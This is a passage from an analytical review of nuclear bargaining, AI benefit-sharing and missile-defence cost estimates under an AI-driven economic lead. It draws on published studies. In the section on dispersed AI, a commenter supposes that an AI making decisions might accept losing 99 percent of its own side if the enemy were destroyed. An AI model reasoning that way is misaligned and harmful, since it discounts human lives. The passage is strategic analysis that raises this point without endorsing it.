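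China's confidence in its arsenal affects the first of Delaney's estimates. If Chinese leaders thought their submarines and missiles would survive, they would have less reason to expect American superintelligence to remove them from power, and less reason to risk war by attacking data centres. They might then tolerate a growing economic gap that they would try to stop if they expected to lose their deterrent. Russia might be less patient because, as Delaney notes, it has little chance of competing in AI by other means.

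## Bargaining models of a lagging nuclear state's claim to AI gains

Sabotage might slow the leader's growth, but it would bring the lagging state no income. A lagging state that could not stop the growth might instead demand part of the proceeds, as money, technology or access to the leader's AI models. It might have little to sell in return, but it could raise the risk of a nuclear war, in which the leader would have far more wealth to lose.

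### A brinkmanship model

Suppose the lagging state demands a payment of x. If the leader refuses, the lagging state takes steps, such as putting its missiles on alert, that create a probability p of nuclear catastrophe. The catastrophe would cost the leader D and the lagging state d. Refusing therefore costs the leader pD on average, and it should pay if

x < pD

The lagging state doesn't know whether the leader will pay. Let q be the chance that it does. The threat then brings in x with probability q and an expected loss of pd with probability 1 − q, so making it is worthwhile if

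qx > (1 − q)pd

Say the leader produces 100 units a year, the lagging state produces 5, and each would lose a year's output in a catastrophe. The lagging state demands 5 units and threatens a 5 percent risk of catastrophe if the leader refuses. The leader would lose 5 units on average by refusing, the same as by conceding, so it is indifferent between the two. The lagging state would lose only 0.25 units on average from the same risk, so it gains on average from making the threat if q, the probability that the leader concedes, is above about 5 percent. On these numbers, a poor state should make the demand even if the leader will very probably reject it.

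But counting only lost output leaves out the government's people, its cities and its own survival. If it values its survival at 100 units, the risk carries an expected loss of 5, equal to the payment it would gain. The threat is then worth making only if the leader is more likely than not to give in.

If the lagging state asks for the most the leader would concede, so that x = pD, the probability p drops out of the second condition, which becomes q > d/(D + d). A larger risk lets the lagging state ask for more, but the chance of success the threat requires depends only on how the two sides' losses compare. The risk is 5 percent throughout the table.

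| Leader's loss (D) | Lagging state's loss (d) | Largest payment the leader would make | Chance of success the threat needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 5% |
| 100 | 100 | 5 | 50% |
| 200 | 100 | 10 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 9% |

The leader's growth therefore helps the lagging state by giving the leader more to lose. When D is 1,000, the lagging state can demand 50 units at the same risk, or keep its demand at 5 and threaten a risk of only half a percent. The effect is probably smaller than the table implies, because a tenfold rise in output doesn't make the leader value its citizens ten times as much. If the leader values its people and its output at 100 each, tenfold growth in output raises D from 200 to 1,100, which is a 5.5-fold increase.

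### Whether the leader would believe the threat

These figures depend on the lagging state always carrying out its threat. But once the leader has refused, the lagging state gains nothing by raising the risk, and if it values its survival at 100, a 5 percent risk means an average loss of 5 units. It would do better to back down, and the leader can foresee this. If the leader sees only a one-in-five chance that the lagging state will go ahead, a threatened risk of 5 percent amounts to 1 percent, and the leader will concede no more than 1 unit. To get 5 units, the lagging state would have to threaten a 25 percent risk. It would lose 25 units on average by carrying out that threat, so the leader would have even less reason to believe it.

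In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which the states bid with nuclear risk or limited nuclear strikes. The bigger, stronger side usually wins a conventional war, but in a nuclear crisis the balance of resolve counts for at least as much as military strength. Fearon therefore thinks a state without AGI could resist extortion over its vital interests. But demanding a share of someone else's AI profits is closer to committing extortion than to resisting it, and nuclear blackmail has a mixed record at best.

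A demand for economic gains can be hard to tell apart from a demand about survival. If the leader's trade embargo has caused shortages that threaten the lagging state's government, a demand to lift the embargo concerns that government's survival. A nuclear threat to obtain grain or medicine is therefore more believable than one to obtain dividends, although a secure supply of grain would be worth much less than a share of an AI-driven economy.

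Schelling's brinkmanship partly solves this problem, because the lagging state can raise the risk in small steps. It could create a 1 percent risk each month for up to five months. Each month it would accept an average loss of 1 unit for a chance to gain 5, which is easier to believe than that it would accept a loss of 5 all at once.

However, the leader also has to hold out for only a month at a time, and each month carries the same risk, equivalent to 1 unit. After five months, the lagging state has run risks worth as much as the whole payment. It can't undo them, so it has the same reason to continue for a sixth month as it had for the first. Both sides could end up running a much greater risk than the payment justified.

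### Automatic retaliation

A lagging state might also try to automate its decision to launch. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, argue that an automated launch system can make a nuclear threat more believable because a computer won't hold back when carrying out the threat would be irrational, unless someone programs it to. They tested the idea on British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia and warns NATO countries not to give Estonia certain kinds of military help.

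Respondents found explicit nuclear threats more believable than vague ones and were more willing to give in to them, whether or not Russia had automated the launch. All three experiments gave some, though inconsistent, evidence that automation made explicit threats even stronger.

An automated nuclear threat would suit a demand for money as badly as it would suit the small encroachments around Taiwan. Russia could define in advance what counts as military help to Estonia and watch for it, but a payment might be missed because of a late shipment or a dispute over the amount. Even the Soviet Union's dead hand system left the launch decision to a person. If it detected a nuclear explosion and lost contact with the leadership, it passed authority to a lower-level official in a bunker. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to delegate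 nuclear launch to machines, now or in the future.

An automated system would put the lagging state itself at risk, even if the leader paid. If the system had a 0.5 percent chance each year of starting a war by mistake, and the state valued its survival at 100, it would lose an average of 0.5 units a year. Ten years of operation would cancel out a payment of 5. The leader might also arm itself instead of paying. Schwartz and Horowitz report that automated threats produced more support for military spending among the British public than vague threats did.

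### Dispersed and backed-up AI

The leader can weaken the threat by reducing what it would lose. Delaney notes that AI computing power is now very centralized and relatively easy to destroy, but a leader could train its models across many sites and keep backup copies. A commenter on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that a state could restore destroyed AIs from surviving copies after a war. An AI making the decisions might even accept losing 99 percent of its own side if the enemy lost everything, because the remaining 1 percent could rebuild.

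For a human government, backups would change the bargaining much less. As with industry moved into space, the people and cities would still be at risk. Suppose the leader would lose 100 units, 20 of them from AI and the rest of industry. At a 5 percent risk, perfectly protecting those 20 units would cut the largest payment the leader would make from 5 units to 4. Protection is also expensive. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, suggests spare capacity, some of it in allied countries, and preparations for rebuilding, but warns that most of the cost comes in advance and that these measures may slow a state's own AI development. Partial protection may achieve little, because an attacker can target whatever remains exposed.

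Fast growth might limit the economic damage more than backups would. An economy that has lost 90 percent of its capacity must grow tenfold to recover, which would take decades at ordinary growth rates but only a little over three years if output doubled annually. So although growth gives the leader more to lose, it also lets the leader replace its losses sooner. But the leader could not replace the people who had died, and it would need enough surviving factories, power stations and chips to grow at that rate. A third country might also overtake it in the meantime.

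The essay's author replies to the commenter that states are easy to threaten as long as they care about their civilians. Automation could weaken this concern, because an automated economy no longer needs civilians as workers or soldiers. Leaders who were safe themselves might then take greater risks to seize resources. As an example, the author imagines an accidental war over an American demand for more of the Moon's surface. In the model, a government that cares little about its civilians has a low D, and so has little reason to make concessions. It could also use nuclear risk to make its own demands, since a state that cares less about a catastrophe can more readily threaten one.

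### A leader that can easily afford to share

A very rich leader might find it simpler to pay the lagging state. If each doubling of income is worth the same to both states, a payment of 5 units matters about 14 times as much to a lagging state that produces 5 as to a leader that produces 100. If the leader produces 1,000, the same payment still doubles the lagging state's income but takes only half a percent of the leader's, so it matters about 140 times as much to the lagging state.

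The leader might also offer the money before being threatened, because a state that receives regular payments has more to lose from a war. Suppose the lagging state values its survival at 100 units and expects payments of 5 units a year for the next 20 years. Ignoring interest, the payments double its potential loss from war to 200. A new demand for 5 units, backed by a 5 percent risk of war if the leader refuses, would then need a 67 percent chance of success to be worthwhile, up from 50 percent without the payments.

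Giving in to a threat is different, because it invites further threats. If the lagging state could repeat its demand every year, the leader's payments would have a present value of 100 units at a 5 percent discount rate. One crisis with a 5 percent risk would bring the leader an expected loss of only 5 units when D is 100. The leader should therefore refuse if it thinks one refusal would end the demands. But the lagging state also has a reason to carry out its threat, since doing so would protect a long series of future payments. Concern for reputation makes both sides more stubborn, and we can't predict from it which will back down.

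There are nine nuclear-armed states, including the leader, and if it paid one, the others might soon demand payment too. Paying all eight 5 units each would take 40 percent of the leader's output if it produced 100 units, but only 4 percent if it produced 1,000. Growth would make these payments affordable, but they would give states without nuclear weapons a new reason to build them.

### Proposals for sharing AI gains

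Researchers have proposed many ways for countries to share the gains from AI, though mostly for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) sorts the options by whether countries would share resources such as chips and data, access to finished models, or money. Some supporters want to help poorer countries grow faster or depend less on foreign technology. Others see sharing as a way for leading states to win partners, spread safety standards or persuade rivals not to race.

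Dennis and colleagues do not list nuclear leverage among the motives for sharing AI benefits. They come closest in a scenario where the United States, extremely dominant in AI, might offer competitors restricted and conditional benefits to reassure them that their fundamental economic and security interests were safe. A rival's nuclear weapons would be an obvious reason to reassure it, but Dennis and colleagues don't mention them here. They expect such programmes to be more difficult, politically and for security reasons, than other kinds of sharing.

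Proposals for AI treaties use benefits as an incentive to join. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that sharing AI resources and technology could attract states not at the forefront of AI. It also describes a plan in which an international body certifies states that meet common standards, and certified states restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* combines redistribution and technology transfer with controls on the spread of dangerous capabilities, mainly to help countries that might otherwise miss out on AI.

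The forum essay *towards mutually assured cooperation* gives nuclear weapons a larger role, arguing that states facing permanent subordination might consider military options, including nuclear ones, before a rival's AI became decisive. It proposes a shared AI programme under multilateral oversight. It treats nuclear risk as a danger that all states have reason to avoid, and doesn't suggest that a state should use that risk to demand payment.

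Tan calculates how large a share would remove the incentive to deploy AGI too early. Let I be the cost of deployment, π the probability that the AGI stays under control, and C the loss to each country if it doesn't. A treaty would have to give the second country at least

S* = (1 − π)C / (I + 2(1 − π)C)

of the AGI's value. With I at 10 and π at 0.9, this share is 33 percent if C is 100 and 48 percent if C is 1,000. These are much larger than the 5 units out of 100 in the brinkmanship example. Two evenly matched countries might agree to such terms in advance, because either could turn out to need them. A lagging state that already knows it has lost is in a weaker position, and can offer the leader little except a lower risk of war.

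### Why promises of future shares are hard to enforce

Even if the leader agreed to share, it might stop once it had pulled further ahead. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a leader that wants to keep a rival out of a technology race. If the leader promises regular payments, it will have no reason to keep paying once it is so far ahead that the rival can no longer race effectively. The rival foresees this and rejects the deal. A single payment at the start also fails, because the rival can take the money and keep racing.

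Sharing technology can succeed where money fails because it keeps the rival close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its promise. Stafford and Trager compare this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. But when the rewards for winning are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large, and a tenfold growth lead could well be too large.

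A nuclear arsenal might replace the threat to resume racing. A lagging state loses its ability to race as it falls behind, but it can raise the risk of nuclear war as long as its weapons can survive and reach their targets. In principle, this threat could enforce payments however large the lead became, but the leader would have to believe that its rival would risk war over a missed payment. If the leader saw only a one-in-five chance of this, the arsenal could enforce a payment of 1 unit but not one of 5.

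Other guarantees also become weaker as the leading state grows. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how the United States could promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, and much of its reasoning applies to a promise to pay. A dominant state depends less on its reputation abroad, and its voters may not mind if it breaks a promise to an adversary. Its aims may change as its leaders change or become used to power. Sacrifices made beforehand to show goodwill prove little, because a state that planned to cheat would make them too.

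Patell and Guest also point out that sums which seem very large now may look trivial after massive AI-driven growth. The lagging state therefore faces a dilemma over whether to seek a fixed payment or a share of the leader's output. A fixed payment of 5 units a year would be 5 percent of the leader's output at first, but only 0.05 percent once the leader produced 10,000 units. The leader might keep paying because it would hardly notice the cost, but the lagging state would get almost none of the growth. A 5 percent share would rise to 500 units a year, but the leader would then save 500 units a year by breaking the agreement. If breaking it carried a 5 percent risk of war, the leader would prefer to pay only if a war would cost it more than 10,000 units.

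Patell and Guest consider escrow one of the more promising mechanisms. The leader would set aside assets that it would get back if it kept its promise and lose if it didn't. Assets worth 100 units might secure a payment of 5 a year for a long time, but if the leader owed 500 a year, it could make up for losing them in less than three months by withholding payment. The leader would therefore have to add to the escrow as its economy grew, which is another promise it might break.

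A claim that grows automatically would avoid part of this problem. Dennis and colleagues describe a public fund that would own shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally, so its income would rise with the industry's. But the leader could change the laws governing those companies. Rich countries have a poor record of keeping even modest commitments. In 2023, only five of 31 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich states, exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in foreign aid.

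Sharing access to AI models could even increase the leader's power. A lagging state might come to rely on the models to run its economy and public services, and the leader could then threaten to cut off access. Supplying chips instead would not necessarily remove this risk. Miles Brundage, in another chapter of Kreps and colleagues, suggests that exporters could attach strict conditions to advanced chips, including remote off-switches for buyers who break safety rules.

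The lagging state would do better to demand things that the leader can't take back, such as power stations, machine tools and the designs to make more of them. It should also ask early, while its arsenal is secure and the leader is still unsure how large its lead will become. The leader has good reason to offer food, consumer goods or access it can revoke instead, because a rival with more machine tools could build more missile launchers and decoys.

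## Cost studies of missile defence against a poorer rival

A leading state that doesn't want to pay its rival could spend the money on shooting down the rival's missiles instead. Wealth ought to help, since it can buy interceptors, but the lagging state can respond by buying more missiles, and a missile has always cost much less than the means to stop it. Whether a growth lead can make the leading state safe depends on the size of that cost difference.

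### The cost-exchange ratio

The cost-exchange ratio is what one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends on weapons. In Pimpale's example, stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor, a ratio of 10 to 1 against the defence.

Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, turned this idea into a test in a speech in February 1985. Reagan wanted a shield against Soviet missiles. Nitze argued that the United States should build one only if it worked, could survive an attack, and cost less to expand than the Soviet missile force. If the shield cost more to expand, the Soviet Union would build more missiles.

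Nitze's test compares the costs of defence and offence, not the two sides' budgets, which made sense for two superpowers. A much richer defender can fail the test and still win the spending race, as long as its budget advantage exceeds the cost-exchange ratio. If defence costs three times as much as the offence it counters, a leader that can spend ten times as much as its rival will stay ahead. At a ratio of 10 to 1 it only breaks even, and at 100 to 1 it falls steadily behind.

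The relevant advantage is in spending on missiles and missile defence, not in total output. If a lagging state with a tenth of the leader's output spent 2 percent of it on missiles, and the leader spent 1 percent of its own output on stopping them, the leader would outspend it only fivefold. The lagging state also starts with missiles it has already paid for. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Golden Dome Fact Sheet* (2026), China has about 400 land-based intercontinental missiles and 72 on submarines, and Russia has about 350 on land and 192 on submarines. The leader would have to buy a defence against all of these before it began competing against new ones.

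### Golden Dome

The best recent cost estimates are for Golden Dome, the missile shield President Trump ordered in January 2025. Its most expensive part would be thousands of satellites carrying interceptors, small rockets that destroy a missile by ramming it.

These interceptors would attack during the boost phase, the first three to five minutes of flight, when the missile's engines are burning. The missile is bright and easy to see at that point, and it hasn't yet released its warheads or any decoys. In the midcourse phase, after the engines stop, the warheads coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. They then fall back through the atmosphere in under a minute.

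Interceptors on land or at sea are usually too far away to reach a missile before its boost phase ends, so the defender has to put them in low orbits that pass over the launch sites. But satellites in low orbits circle the planet, so at any moment nearly all of them are too far from the launch sites to intercept a missile launched from them.

In May 2026, *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System*, by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for the US Congress, put the cost of a system of this kind at about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. That covers one layer of interceptors in space, three on the surface, and the sensors and communications to connect them. The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes the details. The space layer accounts for $743 billion. It would keep 7,800 interceptors in orbit, enough to engage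 ten missiles launched together, with two shots at each. Drag from the upper atmosphere brings each interceptor down after about five years, so the United States would have to buy roughly 30,000 over the 20 years, at an average of $22 million each.

Dividing $743 billion by ten gives about $74 billion per missile engaged. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) puts the price of one more intercontinental missile at about $20 million, based on the American Minuteman III. The defence therefore costs about 3,700 times as much per missile engaged as the missile itself.

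However, $74 billion is an average cost, and Nitze's test is about marginal cost, which here means the cost of stopping an eleventh missile. Development costs don't recur, so stopping the eleventh should cost somewhat less. But CBO's design needs about 3,000 satellites per missile over 20 years, which cost $66 billion at $22 million each. Unless larger orders bring the price down, the marginal cost is not much below the average. The marginal cost could also be zero if the lagging state bases its eleventh missile thousands of kilometres from the other ten, because different satellites will be overhead and the leader has already paid for them.

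The missile's price is also too low for a fair comparison because it excludes warheads, silos and crews. If each missile cost $100 million over its lifetime, the ratio would fall to about 740 to 1.

The Pentagon rejects CBO's $1.2 trillion estimate and expects Golden Dome to cost about $185 billion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Pushes Back on CBO's Trillion-Dollar Golden Dome Estimate*. The article quotes Michael Guetlein, the general in charge, as saying of CBO, "They're not estimating what we're building." CBO had to invent a design because the Pentagon hadn't released one, and the Pentagon's figure may cover fewer years. A cheaper system may also stop fewer missiles. CBO says Russia or China could overwhelm even the $1.2 trillion system it costed with their current forces.

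### How many interceptors each missile requires

A simple model shows where these numbers come from. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), an American think tank, published it in September 2026. In FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026), Aaron Stein, Jeffrey Lewis and Sam Lair calculate the "absentee ratio", which compares the number of interceptors in orbit with the number close enough to reach a missile. Their results follow from the equation

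N = 4M sin(L) × (R / (v(b − d) + p))²

Here N is the number of interceptors needed to have one in range of each missile, and M is the number of missiles launched together. L is the latitude of the northernmost launch site, R is the Earth's radius, v is the interceptor's speed and p is the radius of the launch area. The missile's engines burn for b seconds and the interceptor launches d seconds after the missile, so it can travel for b − d seconds and its reach is v(b − d).

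China's densest missile silo field, near Hami, has 110 silos within a radius of about 25 kilometres. If each missile burns for 190 seconds, and orbiting interceptors that fly at 4 kilometres a second are fired 30 seconds after it launches, they can reach it from up to 640 kilometres away. Only about one interceptor in 248 is that close at any moment, so the defender would need 27,319 in orbit to have 110 in range, one for each silo. SpaceX's Starlink, the largest satellite network today, has about 10,500 satellites.

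The table gives FPRI's results for three targets with the same interceptor speed and delay.

| Target | Missiles | Interceptors needed | Initial cost | Yearly replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korean mobile missiles (fast-burning) | 4 | 5,646 | $24 billion | $5 billion |
| Chinese silos at Hami | 110 | 27,319 | $118 billion | $24 billion |
| Russian Sarmat heavy missiles | 34 | 2,646 | $11 billion | $2.3 billion |

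Defence against Russia looks cheap because the cost estimate assumes that interceptors have an extra 100 seconds to hit a missile after its engines stop. A Sarmat may carry about ten warheads and would have released most of them by the end of that time.

These constellations put only one interceptor in range of each missile, so any failed shot lets a missile through. If each shot had an 80 percent chance of success, 20 of 100 missiles would get through against one shot each, four against two shots, and about one against three. Three shots would triple the cost, and these estimates assume that failures are independent. A trick that fooled the first interceptor would probably fool the others.

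Burn time matters so much because the number of interceptors needed depends on the square of each interceptor's reach. North Korea's liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 burns for 289 seconds. After a 45-second delay, an interceptor travelling at 4 kilometres a second has 244 seconds to fly and can cover 976 kilometres. Against a missile that burns for only 100 seconds, it has 55 seconds and can cover 220 kilometres. If we ignore the size of the launch area, the defender needs about 20 times as many interceptors against the faster-burning missile.

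Stein and colleagues cite a 1990 estimate by the physicist Richard Garwin that a solid-fuelled missile could burn out in 100 seconds if it were only 5 percent heavier. If China replaced the Hami missiles with ones like this, the equation gives about 130,000 interceptors instead of 27,319, and the initial cost rises from $118 billion to about $560 billion. If the replacement cost China $10 billion, the leader would have to spend about $44 for every dollar China spent just to restore its earlier position, before paying to replace the extra satellites that fall out of orbit each year.

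The leader's own improvements help less. Doubling the interceptors' speed would cut the number needed at Hami to 7,094, but raise each satellite's weight from 715 kilograms to over five tonnes and the total cost to $171 billion. Cutting the delay from 30 seconds to 15 would save about a sixth of the interceptors. AI might make this possible, but nobody would have time to decide whether to fire. The system might shoot at a peaceful space launch or waste its interceptors on cheap decoy rockets.

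Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller, who supported space interceptors, devised the method in 1990 and used it to argue that such a defence would be cost-effective at the margin, as Nitze required. They assumed that interceptors had 600 seconds to stop the Soviet SS-18. But Stein and colleagues calculate that the missile's engines burned for only about 245 to 264 seconds, and that the burn and warhead release together took under 360 seconds. With a 30-second delay, Canavan and Teller's assumption makes the constellation about three times too small.

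### What the estimates have in common

The studies differ on what a satellite would cost. FPRI assumes that an interceptor costs $1.3 million, which Stein and colleagues consider unrealistically low, and that launching it costs $4,200 a kilogram. Launch then makes up about 70 percent of the cost. CBO assumes that a satellite costs $22 million and that launching it costs $500 a kilogram, so launch makes up less than 5 percent.

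The Hami constellation would initially cost about $45 billion using FPRI's low interceptor cost and CBO's low launch cost, or about $600 billion at CBO's price per satellite. Even the cheaper version would cost around $2 billion per missile over 20 years, roughly 100 times the price of the missile.

The need for more satellites could cancel out the savings from cheaper rockets, which supporters of Golden Dome often cite. Launch prices have fallen from about $10,000 a pound in the older studies to about $1,200, according to Breaking Defense's *Golden Dome's need for more SBIs may moot savings from lower launch* (2025). But those studies considered only a few North Korean missiles, and a defence against more of them would need many more satellites.

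The American Physical Society's estimates of the interceptors needed are higher than FPRI's. Its panel of physicists estimates that stopping one solid-fuelled North Korean Hwasong-18 would take 1,600 interceptors if they fired almost automatically, or 3,600 with 30 seconds to decide. Stopping ten with the same decision time would take 36,000. Much of the difference from FPRI's figures comes from timing. FPRI allows 30 seconds in total between the missile's launch and the interceptor's, while the physicists allow 45 seconds to detect and track the missile plus 30 to decide. They also count the time an interceptor needs to reach full speed.

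The physicists estimate that the first deployment against ten slower-burning Hwasong-15s would cost $100 billion to $180 billion. They conclude that each dollar spent on another missile would force the defence to spend about $1,000, and that the ratio would still be very bad for the defence if their estimate were off by a factor of ten.

Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute estimates that the defender needs about 950 satellites for each enemy missile, according to Reason's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Could Cost $3.6 Trillion* (2025). Taxpayers for Common Sense reports his institute's figures for 250 missiles launched together. Stopping them in the boost phase would take 249,500 interceptors and more than $6 trillion over 20 years. Stopping them in midcourse, when interceptors have more time, would take 100,000 interceptors and nearly $1.5 trillion.

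The next table compares these estimates with the $20 million missile. The costs cover 20 years, except for the American Physical Society's, which cover only the first deployment. The last column gives the ratio if AI cut the leader's costs tenfold. To break even, the leader would then need a budget that many times its rival's.

| Estimate | Cost per missile engaged | Ratio | Ratio after a tenfold cut |
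|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | $74 billion | 3,700 to 1 | 370 to 1 |
| Harrison, boost phase | $24 billion | 1,200 to 1 | 120 to 1 |
| American Physical Society | $10–18 billion | about 1,000 to 1 | about 100 to 1 |
| Harrison, midcourse | $6 billion | 300 to 1 | 30 to 1 |
| FPRI, Hami silos | $5.3 billion | 270 to 1 | 27 to 1 |

Most of these ratios are averages, and they cover different threats, so the differences between rows mean little. But all are far above ten. At today's costs, neither a state with ten times its rival's output nor the United States, with fifteen times Russia's, could win this race.

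### Whether AI could invert the ratio

Pimpale argues that these prices reflect the cost of human thought more than the cost of materials. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, but its camera, housing and electronics may cost only a few thousand. The rest is mostly the cost of design and testing, spread over few sales. Defence products also need more paperwork and engineers with security clearances. If AI did this work in the leading state but not in the lagging one, the leader's costs would fall while its rival's stayed the same.

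He predicts a tenfold saving, but his example assumes a hundredfold one, with the price of an interceptor falling from $10 million to $100,000 while a missile still costs $1 million. A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. That would be enough for a richer state, but it would not make interceptors cheaper than missiles.

The company accounts Pimpale cites make even a tenfold cut in costs look difficult. At two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, the companies would also have to cut the cost of building and launching their rockets by about 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale thinks cheaper components would provide some of this cut and robots could provide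 more, although his forecast doesn't depend on them.

Mass production would already achieve part of the same saving. A company that builds 30,000 satellites spreads its design costs over all of them, so eliminating those costs would lower the price of each satellite by less than at a company that builds 30. FPRI also assumes an interceptor price that is a small fraction of estimates based on past designs. The last column of the table cuts FPRI's figures by a further factor of ten, which probably counts some of the saving twice.

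Combining cheaper weapons with a growth lead also calls for caution, because part of the leader's larger output may be the same fall in costs, measured another way. If interceptors became ten times cheaper and the leader had ten times its rival's budget, it could win at any ratio below 100 to 1 if the two advantages multiplied in full. They multiply only to the extent that weapons become cheaper relative to everything else the leader produces.

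A state with a large enough lead would still win. On CBO's figures with a tenfold cut, the leader needs about 370 times its rival's budget. In some explosive growth models, the lead grows from tenfold to beyond that point within a year. The lagging state would then depend on its existing missiles and on how long the leader took to build its defence.

A leading state might need to stop only the missiles that survive its first strike. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale proposes about 100,000 space interceptors for this and thinks cheaper production could bring them within a superpower's normal defence budget. At CBO's price, they would cost $2.2 trillion, plus $440 billion a year to replace. If the price fell tenfold, they would cost $220 billion, plus $44 billion a year, so the budget claim is reasonable if he is right about cheaper production.

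A defence with 100,000 interceptors could engage about 400 missiles on FPRI's figures for Hami, 130 on CBO's, 100 on Harrison's, and 28 on the American Physical Society's, which are for a solid-fuelled missile and allow time for a decision. China has about 470 long-range missiles. If all of them were intact, hundreds would get through on most of these estimates. If a first strike had destroyed 90 percent, about 47 would be left, and the defence could engage them all on every estimate except the American Physical Society's.

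A first strike also raises the lagging state's costs. If only one missile in ten survives, it must buy ten to be able to fire one, so each surviving missile costs $200 million instead of $20 million. Every ratio in the table falls by a factor of ten, although the leader must also pay for the strike. With a tenfold budget, a tenfold fall in costs and a strike that destroys nine missiles in ten, the leader could win at ratios up to 1,000 to 1, which is about the middle of the published range. The lagging state's best response would again be to hide its missiles, since raising the share that survives from one in ten to one in two would improve the ratio fivefold without adding any missiles.

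### Building time

The American Physical Society expects a space-based defence to take a decade or more to design and build, and about as long again to expand significantly. Pimpale's estimate of two to five years covers both the defence and the first-strike weapons.

Launching the satellites might not be the main obstacle. The 27,319 interceptors for Hami would weigh about 19,500 tonnes, which would take roughly 1,100 flights of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, or about 200 of its much larger Starship if that can carry 100 tonnes. But the satellites last only five years, so the leader can't spread the launches over a long period. If it launched them at a steady rate over ten years, half would have fallen out of orbit by the end. It has to launch at least a fifth of the constellation every year for as long as it wants a defence.

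Testing may be harder to speed up. The United States has spent about $400 billion on missile defence over more than 65 years, and the American Physical Society says that no system has yet been shown to work against a realistic intercontinental attack. Pimpale accepts that even an infinitely capable AI would eventually have to wait for experiments. A richer state could run more tests at once, but it would be testing against its own guesses about its rival's missiles.

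The lagging state could also attack the constellation while it was incomplete. In 1990, a study at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found that undefended satellites would cost about 40 times as much as the small ground-launched weapons needed to destroy them. Stein and colleagues warn that the anti-satellite missiles China and Russia have built are probably much more expensive than the weapons in the study. The lagging state might not need to destroy many satellites, though. It could open a gap above its launch sites and fire through it within about 200 seconds, before other satellites moved in to fill it.

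### Decoys and other ways to deliver a weapon

Ground-based interceptors seem to be better value than orbiting ones. They can last 20 years or more, and they stay in position, while orbiting interceptors spend most of their time out of range. For the American interceptors now in Alaska and California, the kill vehicle alone, which rams the warhead, costs about $60 million in today's money. Pimpale gives these interceptors a 55 percent chance of success per shot, so a warhead would have about a 4 percent chance of getting past four of them. The four kill vehicles would cost $240 million, or 12 times the price of the attacking missile. At that ratio, a state with a tenfold economic lead would come close to breaking even, and a modest fall in costs would put it ahead.

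Decoys undo most of this advantage. Ground-based interceptors reach their targets in midcourse, where there is no air to slow light objects, so a balloon travels alongside a real warhead. If each missile released five decoys that the defence could not tell from the warhead, the defence would face six targets per missile, and the ratio would rise from 12 to 72. The American Physical Society lists decoys and similar countermeasures among the unsolved problems. Better AI might distinguish the warhead by small differences in heat or motion. It might also help the lagging state design better decoys, and that state would know which decoys it had built.

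In the boost phase, a decoy has to be an entire rocket, but the lagging state could build unarmed missiles with crude guidance for less than real ones, and each would draw an interceptor. It could also give each warhead its own small engine, so that destroying the vehicle that normally releases the warheads would no longer stop them all. Russia tested this design in 2017.

The lagging state could also bypass the defence. The American Physical Society mentions nuclear-armed cruise missiles, underwater drones, and short-range missiles fired from ships near the American coast. A cruise missile stays inside the atmosphere, so an interceptor in space cannot target it. The leader would need a separate defence against it, with its own cost-exchange ratio.

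Ships and drones would deliver warheads much more slowly than intercontinental missiles, and a leader with ten times its rival's output could afford to patrol its coasts closely. But the leader would have to pay for every layer of defence at once, while the lagging state could wait to see which layers the leader had built and then spend its money on whichever route was still cheapest.

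## Technical studies of finding and disabling hidden nuclear forces

Missile defence becomes much cheaper if a first strike has already destroyed most of the rival's missiles. The leading state would have to find the missiles to destroy them, or else cut them off from the people who can order a launch. Researchers have published many estimates of how hard this would be, but they lacked access to the most important data. Daryl Press, in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, doubts that anyone outside a few Pentagon offices can measure the balance between hiders and hunters precisely. He thinks even Russia and China are probably unsure how well their own forces would survive.

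### Silos

Silos are the easiest targets to find, and Keir Lieber and Press argue that they have also become much easier to destroy. Their 2017 study, summarised in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, combines unclassified models with geospatial analysis. They estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and would have about a 90 percent chance today. Press estimates that two warheads from land-based missiles had a 79 percent chance of destroying a silo in 1985 and would have a 96 percent chance now. An attack on 200 silos with two such warheads each would have left about 42 intact in 1985 and would leave about eight now.

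Eight missiles could still destroy several cities, and these figures leave out any missiles that the victim launches on warning. But the figures suggest that a lagging state can no longer rely on hardened silos to protect its missiles. Better guidance produced most of this change without advanced AI, so a growth lead would add less against silos than against hidden forces.

Lieber and Press's case about hidden forces rests more on trends. Satellites, drones and signals collection have improved, and computers can process far more of the data. They conclude that mobility no longer guarantees survival. They think powerful states can still keep survivable forces, but expect weaker ones to struggle. In the exchange *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas object that Lieber and Press give no technically valid basis for applying this conclusion to American submarines. Ludvik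 (2017), in *Article Review 88*, accepts that submarines have been vulnerable and could be again, but does not think Lieber and Press show that they are vulnerable now.

### Submarines

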